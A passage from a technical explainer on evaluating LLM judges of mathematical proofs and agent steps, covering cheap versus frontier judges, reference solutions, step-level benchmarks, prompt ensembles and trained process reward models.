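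| Gemma-4-31B | High | 79.5% | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | – | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

GPT-OSS cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus and agreed with the human graders slightly more often. That lead means little, because when Grayzel ran the cheap judges three more times, GPT-OSS ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, with an average of 85.1%. DeepSeek averaged 88.1%. The evidence is firmer that neither cheap judge was worse than Opus or Gemini by more than five percentage points, within the usual statistical uncertainty. This held when Grayzel used the four-run averages, and when the analysis accounted for all 200 proofs coming from only 30 problems.

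The prices are from May 2026, and the comparison doesn't cover flagship models released since then. It also doesn't show that any of these judges is good enough for a particular purpose. Even the best judge disagreed with the human graders on roughly one proof in eight, and paying a hundred times more would have resulted in about as many disagreements.

Grayzel attributes the small gap between cheap and expensive judges partly to the reference solution, noting that cheap judges without one have trailed frontier judges by about 10% in accuracy. But this compares results from different studies. Running the same judges on the same proofs without the reference would be a better test.

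#### Where the cheap judges fell short

Gemma was clearly worse than the expensive judges. It agreed with the human graders 6 points less often than Opus did (90% confidence interval 3 to 9.5 points), and it was typically too generous when it erred. Giving a cheap model a reference solution does not guarantee that it will judge accurately, so a developer has to test the particular model.

That test should use the kind of material the developer works with, because the ranking of judges can change with the dataset. On the full set of 1,000 proofs from which the original 200 came, DeepSeek had the highest kappa of the three cheap judges, at 0.717, and Gemma the lowest, at 0.604. The order reversed when Grayzel repeated the experiment on 435 proofs from ProofBench, the test set introduced in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, with Gemma highest at 0.730 and DeepSeek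 lowest at 0.609.

The expensive judges were also better at ranking proofs. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which measure how closely each judge's ordering of the proofs follows the human ordering. Opus and Gemini scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and the cheap judges between 0.62 and 0.68. The gap could be an accident of the sample, because the cheap judges scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs. Grayzel could not afford to run the expensive judges on the full set, so it is unknown whether they would still have done better there.

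Ranking matters more for judging progress. A developer who wants to reward partial solutions needs a judge that can distinguish a quarter-finished argument from a half-finished one. None of these judges could record that difference, because the scale had no scores between 1 and 6. The study supports using a cheap judge to decide whether a finished proof passes, but gives much less support for using one to award partial credit.

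It also doesn't test whether judges locate errors correctly. Each judge gave one score to a whole proof, so a judge could fail a proof for the wrong reason and still agree with the human grader. A judge that marks step 5 of the rectangle solution as wrong instead of step 4 would score just as well on this test, but it would mislead a developer who uses step scores in training.

#### The cheap judges were reasoning too

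These results don't support using small models that answer immediately, because Grayzel ran every model at its strongest reasoning setting or let the model decide how much to think. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS agreed with the human graders 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at extra-high effort. Going by the published pass counts, a judge that failed every proof in that sample would have scored 68.5%, so GPT-OSS at minimal effort was barely more useful than that, even with a reference solution.

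Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from default to high did not improve its agreement, which stayed at 84.0%. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. The high setting used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof, compared with 2,400 at the default, and quadrupled the cost. This lack of improvement may be because Gemini's default already included enough reasoning for the task, whereas the minimal setting of GPT-OSS did not. The two tests started from different amounts of reasoning, so they don't show that Gemini needs none.

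### Combining several cheap judges

At these prices, running several cheap judges still costs far less than running one expensive judge. Grayzel expected a majority vote of the three cheap judges to be the safest choice. On the 200 proofs, the vote agreed with the human graders 85.5% of the time, the same as Opus, and cost $1.73. GPT-OSS alone agreed with them slightly more often, at a fifth of the vote's cost.

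The full set of 1,000 proofs shows the effect of voting more clearly. Precision and recall here refer to the label "pass", so passing bad proofs lowers precision and failing good ones lowers recall.

| Judge or rule | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.717 | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.668 | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.604 | 64.0% | 95.3% |
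| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 0.711 | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must pass | 87.9% | 0.725 | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof raised precision by 11 points over a majority vote but lowered recall by more than 13 points. Overall agreement hardly changed. Grayzel noticed the unanimous rule's advantage during the analysis, then predicted that it would win outright on the 600 proofs not yet used, but it only tied with the majority vote. Both rules agreed with the human graders on 87.3% of those proofs, while DeepSeek alone agreed on 87.8%.

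The tradeoff between precision and recall did hold. On the 600 proofs, precision was 86.1% for the unanimous rule and 77.6% for the majority rule. On ProofBench it was 88.7% and 78.6%, but there the unanimous rule missed more than 40% of the proofs that experts had passed. The unanimous rule is therefore the better choice when accepting a bad proof would do more harm than rejecting a good one, and the majority rule is better otherwise.

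Running one model several times can achieve something similar. When a proof counted as passing only if GPT-OSS passed it in all three runs, the model's agreement with the human graders rose to 88.8%, from an average of 85.1% for single runs. Gemma's agreement rose from 81.0% to 84.9%. Both models tend to be lenient, and the rule removes passes that they give only some of the time. DeepSeek, which is stricter, gained less.

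#### Why three judges are not three independent opinions

DeepSeek wrongly passed about 10% of the 659 proofs that the human graders had failed, GPT-OSS about 18% and Gemma about 28%. All three judges wrongly passed the same proof 45 times. If their mistakes were independent, this would have happened roughly three times, or for about 0.5% of the failed proofs.

The scoring scale explains much of the overlap. Human graders had given 32 of those 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, scores that no judge was supposed to return. A judge that considers a proof mostly right but incomplete has to round down to 1 or up to 6, and a 6 counts as a pass. Adding a fourth judge with the same scale would probably not fix this.

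A stronger judge didn't settle the disputes either. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, at extra-high effort, regrade 40 of the proofs on which the unanimous rule and the human graders disagreed, without showing it the human grades or the cheap judges' scores. It agreed with the human graders on 22 proofs and with the cheap judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A more specific marking scheme could answer that question in advance for every judge. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear standards rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

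### When the reference is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. On a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), the reference answer contains a sign error and gives the area as zero instead of 3.

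To measure the effect on judges, the team collected 1,200 answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions from six models, and had three analysts label each as correct or incorrect. The team then removed the ambiguous cases and asked five of the models to judge the remaining answers. Each judge could reason before its verdict, and the team took the majority of five verdicts. The judge saw no reference, a reference it had written itself, or one a person had written or corrected.

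The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, separately for questions the judge could answer correctly and questions it couldn't.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
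| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge, including GPT-4o, was close to useless on the questions it couldn't answer. A reference the judge wrote itself helped little, as one would expect when the judge had the answer wrong. A human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81. These values are best compared along each row, because kappa also depends on how many answers in a group are correct, and each judge has its own two groups.

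Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, agreed with the analysts better when given human references than GPT-4o did with references it had written itself, which supports paying for human references. These models date from 2024, and current ones could answer many more of the questions, so the exact figures will have changed. But a stronger model still has questions it can't answer, and a developer most needs the judge to have a reliable reference for those.

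#### Why a nearly right reference can be worse than none

Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave the judges unsuitable references. When the reference was a wrong answer to the same question, the judges rejected many correct responses. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, probably because judges can detect an irrelevant text more easily than a mistake in a plausible answer. In some cases the judge detected the mistake and overruled the reference, but developers can't count on that.

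The danger is greater for step judging. Suppose the reference for the rectangle wrongly gives "w = 6". A judge that follows its instructions would credit the solver's bad division and deny credit to a solver who found the correct width. A judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, but this one would recur in every attempt. A more capable judge told to match the reference strictly would repeat the mistake more consistently.

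Fu and colleagues guarded against part of this risk. For the Polaris problems, they had Gemini 3 Flash write the reference solutions and discarded those that didn't match the known answers. Together with a check on the format of the points and graphs, this cut the set from 3,509 problems to 2,287. The filter can't catch a bad step in a solution that still reaches the right answer, which Zheng and colleagues found to be common in olympiad-level solutions. The next stage doesn't repair such a step either, because the model writing the reasoning points is told to treat the reference as correct and to describe an informal argument as it stands instead of replacing it with a rigorous one.

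#### Spending expert time on references

A model can write some of the references if people check them. Krumdick and colleagues found that most of the difference in judging accuracy between human-written and GPT-4o references disappeared when people had checked the GPT-4o references and found them correct. Checking a reference is usually much less work than writing one. In their finance benchmark, each question and its reference answer took about an hour to create.

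Model-written references have a drawback when the same model also supplies the answers. Judges were already more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', and using a reference they had written themselves widened that gap. The team warns that this bias could persist even after people have checked the reference. A developer training a solver from one model family would do better to take the references from another family.

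Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge is trustworthy on a question only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference. Where the final answers are known, a developer with limited expert time can therefore have the judge attempt every problem first and send experts the references for those it gets wrong. For step judging, the experts should check the individual reasoning points as well as the final answer, because the judge will compare each attempt with those points.

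## Judging steps without a reference solution

Sometimes no correct reference solution is available, because nobody has solved the problem yet or experts lack the time to check a reference for every task. The judge then has to work out what the solver should have done.

To check step 4 of the rectangle solution, "So w = 6", the judge has to redo the division. Step 5 is harder to judge because it correctly doubles the width and multiplies 6 × 12 to get 72. If the judge only checks whether step 5 follows from step 4, it will accept the step. Comparing the result with the problem reveals a perimeter of 36 instead of 30, but the judge still has to trace the contradiction back to step 4.

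In longer arguments, the judge also has to detect any case the solver left out. An omission is harder to catch than a division error because there is no wrong statement to recompute. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad proof that splits a problem into cases but omits the case where a certain whole number is even. The human annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. On another problem, the same judge accepted a general claim that the solver had shown only at a single point.

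### ProcessBench and harder tests

Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench in December 2024. A judge reads a problem and a numbered solution, and returns the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds no error. The set has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models. Three experts had to agree on where the first error was, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions, which the models under test did not receive.

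The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o, then a leading general model, and two early reasoning models.

| Judge | Grade-school problems | Hardest olympiad-level group | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The reasoning models did better than GPT-4o at every level, and o1-mini's lead was about twice as large on the hardest group as on the easiest. But the three models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from reasoning. QwQ also had the advantage of a majority vote over eight attempts.

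ProcessBench no longer helps much to choose between strong judges. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and three recent Claude models on it and got averages between 79.8 and 84.9. These are no better than o1-mini's average two years earlier, although the prompts differed. The newer models are far better at mathematics, so their remaining disagreements with the benchmark probably come more from the labels and labelling rules than from the judges' ability.

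Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on Hard2Verify, their set of 1,860 labelled steps from 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Models from late 2025 still got clearly different scores on it. The table shows balanced F1 for six of the judges, first for labelling every step and then for naming the first error.

| Judge | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
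| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 16.0 |

The weaker judges mostly failed by accepting wrong steps. Some of the low scores for identifying the first error came from the prompt, which asked for the step number directly. When the team asked for a label on every step and took the first rejected one, Gemini's score rose to 62.8 and gpt-oss-20B's to 57.8, but Qwen3-8B's fell to 29.1. Labelling every step probably makes a capable judge check each one more closely, but developers would benefit from testing both prompts on the model they plan to use.

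Another approach is to reorganise the proof before judging it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, rewrite a proof as separate modules, check each module, and map its findings back to the original steps. On Hard2Verify, this method found every error in about as many proofs as direct judging did. It did better than direct judging on ArxivMathGradingBench.

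### The same judges with and without thinking

The most direct evidence on whether thinking helps a step judge comes from agents. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had five models attempt 200 tasks, which produced 1,000 attempts with 8,509 steps. The tasks come from four existing test sets:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that require combining several facts.
- **GAIA** has harder research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files.
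- **BFCL** requires an agent to call software functions over several turns.
- **τ²-Bench** has long customer-service conversations.

The judge receives the task, the available tools and the full record of the attempt, and gives each of the agent's steps one of three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and repeating a failed action without changing the approach counts as wrong. On the rectangle problem, "30 is an even number" would get 0 because the scale combines correctness with progress.

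Every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Steps 4 and 5 of the rectangle solution would get −1. If the agent then noticed that the perimeter came to 36 and corrected the width, that step would get +1.

Two people labelled each attempt independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three models, which might have influenced them. To check, the team had other people relabel 100 attempts without the models' suggestions, and their labels matched the originals on 84% of steps.

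Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. Sixteen of them form pairs, one model with thinking and one without. The table gives each pair's step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Overall step accuracy pools the steps from all attempts, so attempts with more steps count for more.

| Judge | Steps, no thinking | Steps, thinking | First error, no thinking | First error, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
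| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |

The other four judges were GPT-5.2-Chat and three Llama models. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 74.8% for steps and 61.1% for first errors. The best Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 54.4% and 42.1%, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-2507 without thinking.

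Thinking raised overall step accuracy in all eight pairs, but usually by less than five points. It usually raised first-error accuracy more, with gains of 4 to 11 points in six pairs, no change in one and a small loss for GPT-5.2.

Thinking helped most clearly on GAIA, where all eight judges became better at locating the first error. On the function-calling tasks in BFCL, it raised Gemini's first-error accuracy from 40.8% to 64.0%, and on τ²-Bench it raised Kimi's from 49.2% to 65.6%. Thinking also seems to help with long attempts. On the longest quarter, Gemini became much less accurate without thinking but stayed relatively stable with it.

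Thinking was least useful on HotpotQA, where the attempts are short. It lowered step accuracy for four of the eight judges, with DeepSeek falling from 74.4% to 70.4%, although seven of the eight got better at finding the first error. On BFCL, GPT-5.2 did worse with thinking, falling from 71.6% to 64.9% on steps and from 52.8% to 44.4% on first errors. GPT-5.2-Chat also had higher overall scores than GPT-5.2 with thinking. Fan and colleagues suspect that tuning for conversation helped the chat model follow exchanges with many turns, but they didn't test this.

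The comparison probably understates the value of reasoning. The prompt tells every judge to analyse the steps one by one before labelling them, so the non-thinking versions also reasoned before their verdicts, though less. A judge that answered immediately might have done worse. The two pairs marked 2507 are less informative than the others because each consists of two separately trained models, not one model with thinking switched on and off.

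Thinking made up for a small difference in model size but not for a large difference in ability. Qwen3-4B with thinking did better than Qwen3-8B without it on both measures. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best of the smaller open models, scored lower with thinking than GPT-5.2, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi did without it.

Some of these scores are also lower than a judge would get by giving every step +1. Going by the published step counts, such a judge would have a step accuracy of roughly 63% overall and about 77% on BFCL. The smallest Qwen judges score below 63% overall even with thinking, and most of the 20 judges score below 77% on BFCL. The strongest commercial and open judges both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. First-error accuracy is a better guide for a developer who wants to know where an agent went wrong, and no judge exceeded 66% on it.

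### Can better prompts replace a frontier judge?

A developer who can't afford a frontier judge could try to get better judgments from a small one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge read an olympiad problem and a proof, without a reference solution or marking scheme, and decided whether the whole proof was correct.

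Across three datasets and three general prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The team also ran each judge three times on every proof. The rate at which all three verdicts matched was up to 25 points lower for the small models than for the frontier ones. This matters if a developer acts on a single verdict, because the same proof could pass on one run and fail on the next.

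Nearly all of the accuracy gap between the small and frontier models came from the small models' leniency. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the solver's invalid argument as if it were sound. In another, it made up the missing justification and accepted the proof. The second mistake suggests that the judge needs to check whether the solver completed the argument, even when the judge could complete it itself.

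Asking for a stricter check isn't enough. One of the three prompts called for a rigorous step-by-step evaluation, and it made all the models reject more correct proofs. GPT-5.2 at high effort had the largest drop, 27.3 points of balanced accuracy.

#### Searching for specialised prompts

Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It found 12 prompts that together caught all but a few of the errors, while the strictest prompt caught only 108 on its own. One prompt told the judge to look for false lemmas by trying simple counterexamples. Another told the judge to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs, which uses the judge's habit of filling gaps to detect them.

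These prompts were too strict for general use, and some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. A second search therefore aimed to balance catching errors with accepting correct proofs. The resulting set has eight prompts but takes 12 calls per proof, because one general grading prompt runs five times. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

With this method, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than either frontier model's. Its consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other small models also improved, even though the team had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B.

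The variety of the prompts mattered. Running the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well, and combining all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one run. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also divides the work, using one check for the final answer and another for whether the reasoning justifies it. Together, the checks agreed with GPT-5.4 much better than either did alone.

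Specialised prompts can close most of the gap between small and frontier models, but only under certain conditions. The frontier models gave one verdict with a general prompt and might also have improved with 12 specialised ones. On IMO-GradingBench, the largest of the three datasets, GPT-OSS-120B with the full set of prompts still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Because the method returns one verdict per proof, the results also don't show that a small judge would find the flawed step.

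#### How large is the gap?

The gap also varies with the measure. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 888 proofs of university-level problems, some from doctoral qualifying exams. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two published rates. In the last column, a verdict counts as right only if the judge's explanation also matches the experts' analysis.

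| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.5 is 9 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b on balanced accuracy, similar to the gap Naik and colleagues found. On balanced F1 it is 21 points ahead, because gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs. A judge that trails by only ten points in balanced accuracy can therefore still miss most errors.

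The frontier models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.8 was far better than gpt-oss-120b at writing proofs but just as lenient in judging them. GPT-5.5 was too strict and rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always for minor omissions or unusual notation. A developer can't assume that a more expensive model will be a better judge.

The last column is the most relevant to step judging. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but gave a satisfactory explanation for only 55.1%. Kong and colleagues note that the first error in a proof is often a slip that is easy to fix, while a later one ruins the argument, so their experts marked both kinds. A judge that stops at the first error could report a typo and miss the more serious error.

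### Small models trained to judge steps

A third option is to train a small model for the task. Earlier trained judges, called process reward models, mostly scored each step without explaining the score, while newer ones reason before they label a step. The earlier models worked well on familiar material but often failed on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 when naming the first error on Hard2Verify.

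#### Learning from good critiques

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) began by prompting open reasoning models to judge steps. Changing a few words in the instructions could move a judge's F1 score by three or four points. Many responses contained no usable verdict, because the model tried to solve the problem itself or got stuck in a loop until it ran out of tokens. Accurate critiques from one 14-billion-parameter model were typically under 3,000 tokens long, while many of the inaccurate ones reached 7,000 or 8,000.

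The team trained its judge, ThinkPRM, on critiques that avoid these problems. QwQ-32B-Preview generated critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human step labels. The team kept only critiques that followed the required format, stayed below a length limit and matched the human label on every step. It then fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these critiques, which contain about 8,000 step labels. Training the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took four and a half hours on a single GPU.

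With training, the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points on the two hardest groups of ProcessBench problems. A gain this large probably means that the untrained model rarely gave a usable verdict. A fairer test of judging ability gave the trained and prompted judges the same number of tokens, and the trained judge scored 7.2 points higher on part of ProcessBench. ThinkPRM also scored up to eight points higher than score-only models trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

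In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a reasoning judge without human step labels. They sample continuations before and after each chunk of a solution and compare their success rates to label the chunk. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. The trained judge was more accurate on ProcessBench than score-only models trained on the same kind of labels. But because the labels come from success rates, they describe progress rather than correctness.

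#### Labels from a proof checker

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get correctness labels from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Claude model writes each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. If the Lean version of a step fails, the ordinary-language step and everything after it count as incorrect. A second model call is meant to exclude failures caused only by the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The trained judge does not require any Lean code as input.

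The judge learns by reinforcement learning. For a flawed proof, its reward is

Reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps rejected) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

A judge that rejects only step 5 of the rectangle solution accepts all three correct steps and catches one of the two wrong ones, so it scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A judge that accepts every step scores zero, because it catches no wrong steps and its overall verdict is also wrong.

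The table compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with three frontier models. LeanPRM-Bench scores are the share of proofs for which a model labels every step correctly, ProcessBench scores are F1, and the other two columns show balanced accuracy on whole solutions.

| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
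| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

The model trained on Lean labels scores close to frontier models on LeanPRM-Bench, but that test comes from the same source as its training data. It trails them by at least 10 points on Hard2Verify and 14 on IMO-GradingBench. On ProcessBench it barely improved. The team suspects this is because the Lean labels mark any unjustified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A trained judge learns the labelling rule along with the mathematics, so the rule should match the one the developer intends to use.

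The gains on Hard2Verify may also be partly due to the untrained model's low starting point. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a score of 52.4 for Qwen3-8B before training and 66.7 after, but Pandit and colleagues had reported 77.6 for the untrained model on the same test and measure. The two studies used different prompts, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted unparseable answers as wrong. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning the answer format, so it makes sense for a developer to try a better prompt before paying for training.

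The labels aren't perfect either. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps that the pipeline had marked as unjustified assumptions, the most common type of error in the data, and considered 13 of them correct and justified. Even so, training a model to judge steps was clearly more useful than training it to solve problems. Qwen3-4B trained to solve problems got better at finding answers, but it did no better than the original model on LeanPRM-Bench and worse on the other tests.

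#### Training for one kind of task

Trained judges get their best results on tests that closely resemble their training data. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of their labelled agent attempts, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations. They rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts'. Adding more difficult examples at first made the model too strict, because most of those proofs were flawed. It accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The team then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data, which raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs to 81.4%.

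On 94 held-out proofs, the trained judge reached a balanced F1 of 79.1, up from 61.5 before training and ahead of GPT-5.5's 70.6. Accepting a proof only if eight separate runs accepted it raised the score to 82.1. The sample is small, and the training proofs came from the same benchmark suite, so the judge might lose its lead on unfamiliar problems. Training a judge makes most sense for developers who have many similar judgments to make and can afford expert labels, including some on new problems for testing.

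## How problem difficulty and solver strength affect the value of a stronger judge

How much a stronger judge adds depends partly on the work it reads. Suppose a weak judge accepts 90% of right work and rejects 50% of wrong work, while a strong judge accepts 95% and rejects 80%. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted work that is right is

Precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

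where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. With a solver that succeeds half the time, the weak judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all attempts rightly and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 wrongly, so 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%, of what it accepts is right.

| Solver's success rate | Accepted work that is right, weak judge | Accepted work that is right, strong judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
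| 95% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 64.3% | 82.6% | 18.3 points |
| 2% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 5.3 points |

The strong judge is most useful in the middle row. In the top row, nearly all the work was already right, so the weak judge may be adequate. In the bottom row, neither judge is adequate, because even the strong judge is wrong about more than nine in ten of the attempts it accepts.

A judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 1.8 for the weak judge and 4.75 for the strong one. At a 2% success rate, the odds start at 1 to 49, so acceptance by the strong judge raises them to only about 1 to 10. For half of the accepted work to be correct at that success rate, a judge that accepts 95% of correct work would have to reject about 98% of wrong work.

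*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as this precision minus the solver's success rate. Verifier gain predicts the improvement when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt or the solver reaches a set limit. In tests on 144 pairings of solver and judge, the prediction became considerably more accurate as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement from retrying by running the judge once on a set of labelled attempts.

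The calculation keeps each judge's two rates fixed, but real judges' rates change with the problem and the solver.

### What changes a judge's error rates

Zhou and colleagues measured these changes with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both solver and judge. The tasks were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems in logic and scientific reasoning. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict on a whole solution, without seeing a reference solution. The team sampled 64 attempts per problem from every model and defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate.

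Difficulty mostly affected how often judges accepted right answers. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject right answers that differ from their own wrong ones. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. A 3-billion-parameter solver correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solver's answer. When GPT-4o rejected right answers on hard problems, 39% of its verdicts contained a solving mistake like this.

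A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

The solver's strength mostly affected how often judges rejected wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A judge that rejects only 17% of wrong answers multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by just 1.2, even if it accepts every right answer.

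Weak solvers often contradict themselves, and a judge can spot the contradiction without solving the problem. For example, when asked for the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A stronger solver is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so there is no contradiction for the judge to find.

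The same trends appeared with two other judging prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on caught more errors as problems became easier, which the other judges did not do consistently. Like the other judges, these two models caught fewer errors from strong solvers than from weak ones.

### A small gap between judges has two possible meanings

The team then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters. They measured verification gain, which is the success rate among the attempts a judge accepts minus the success rate among all attempts. If the judge rejects every attempt, they use the solver's unfiltered success rate in place of the rate among accepted attempts.

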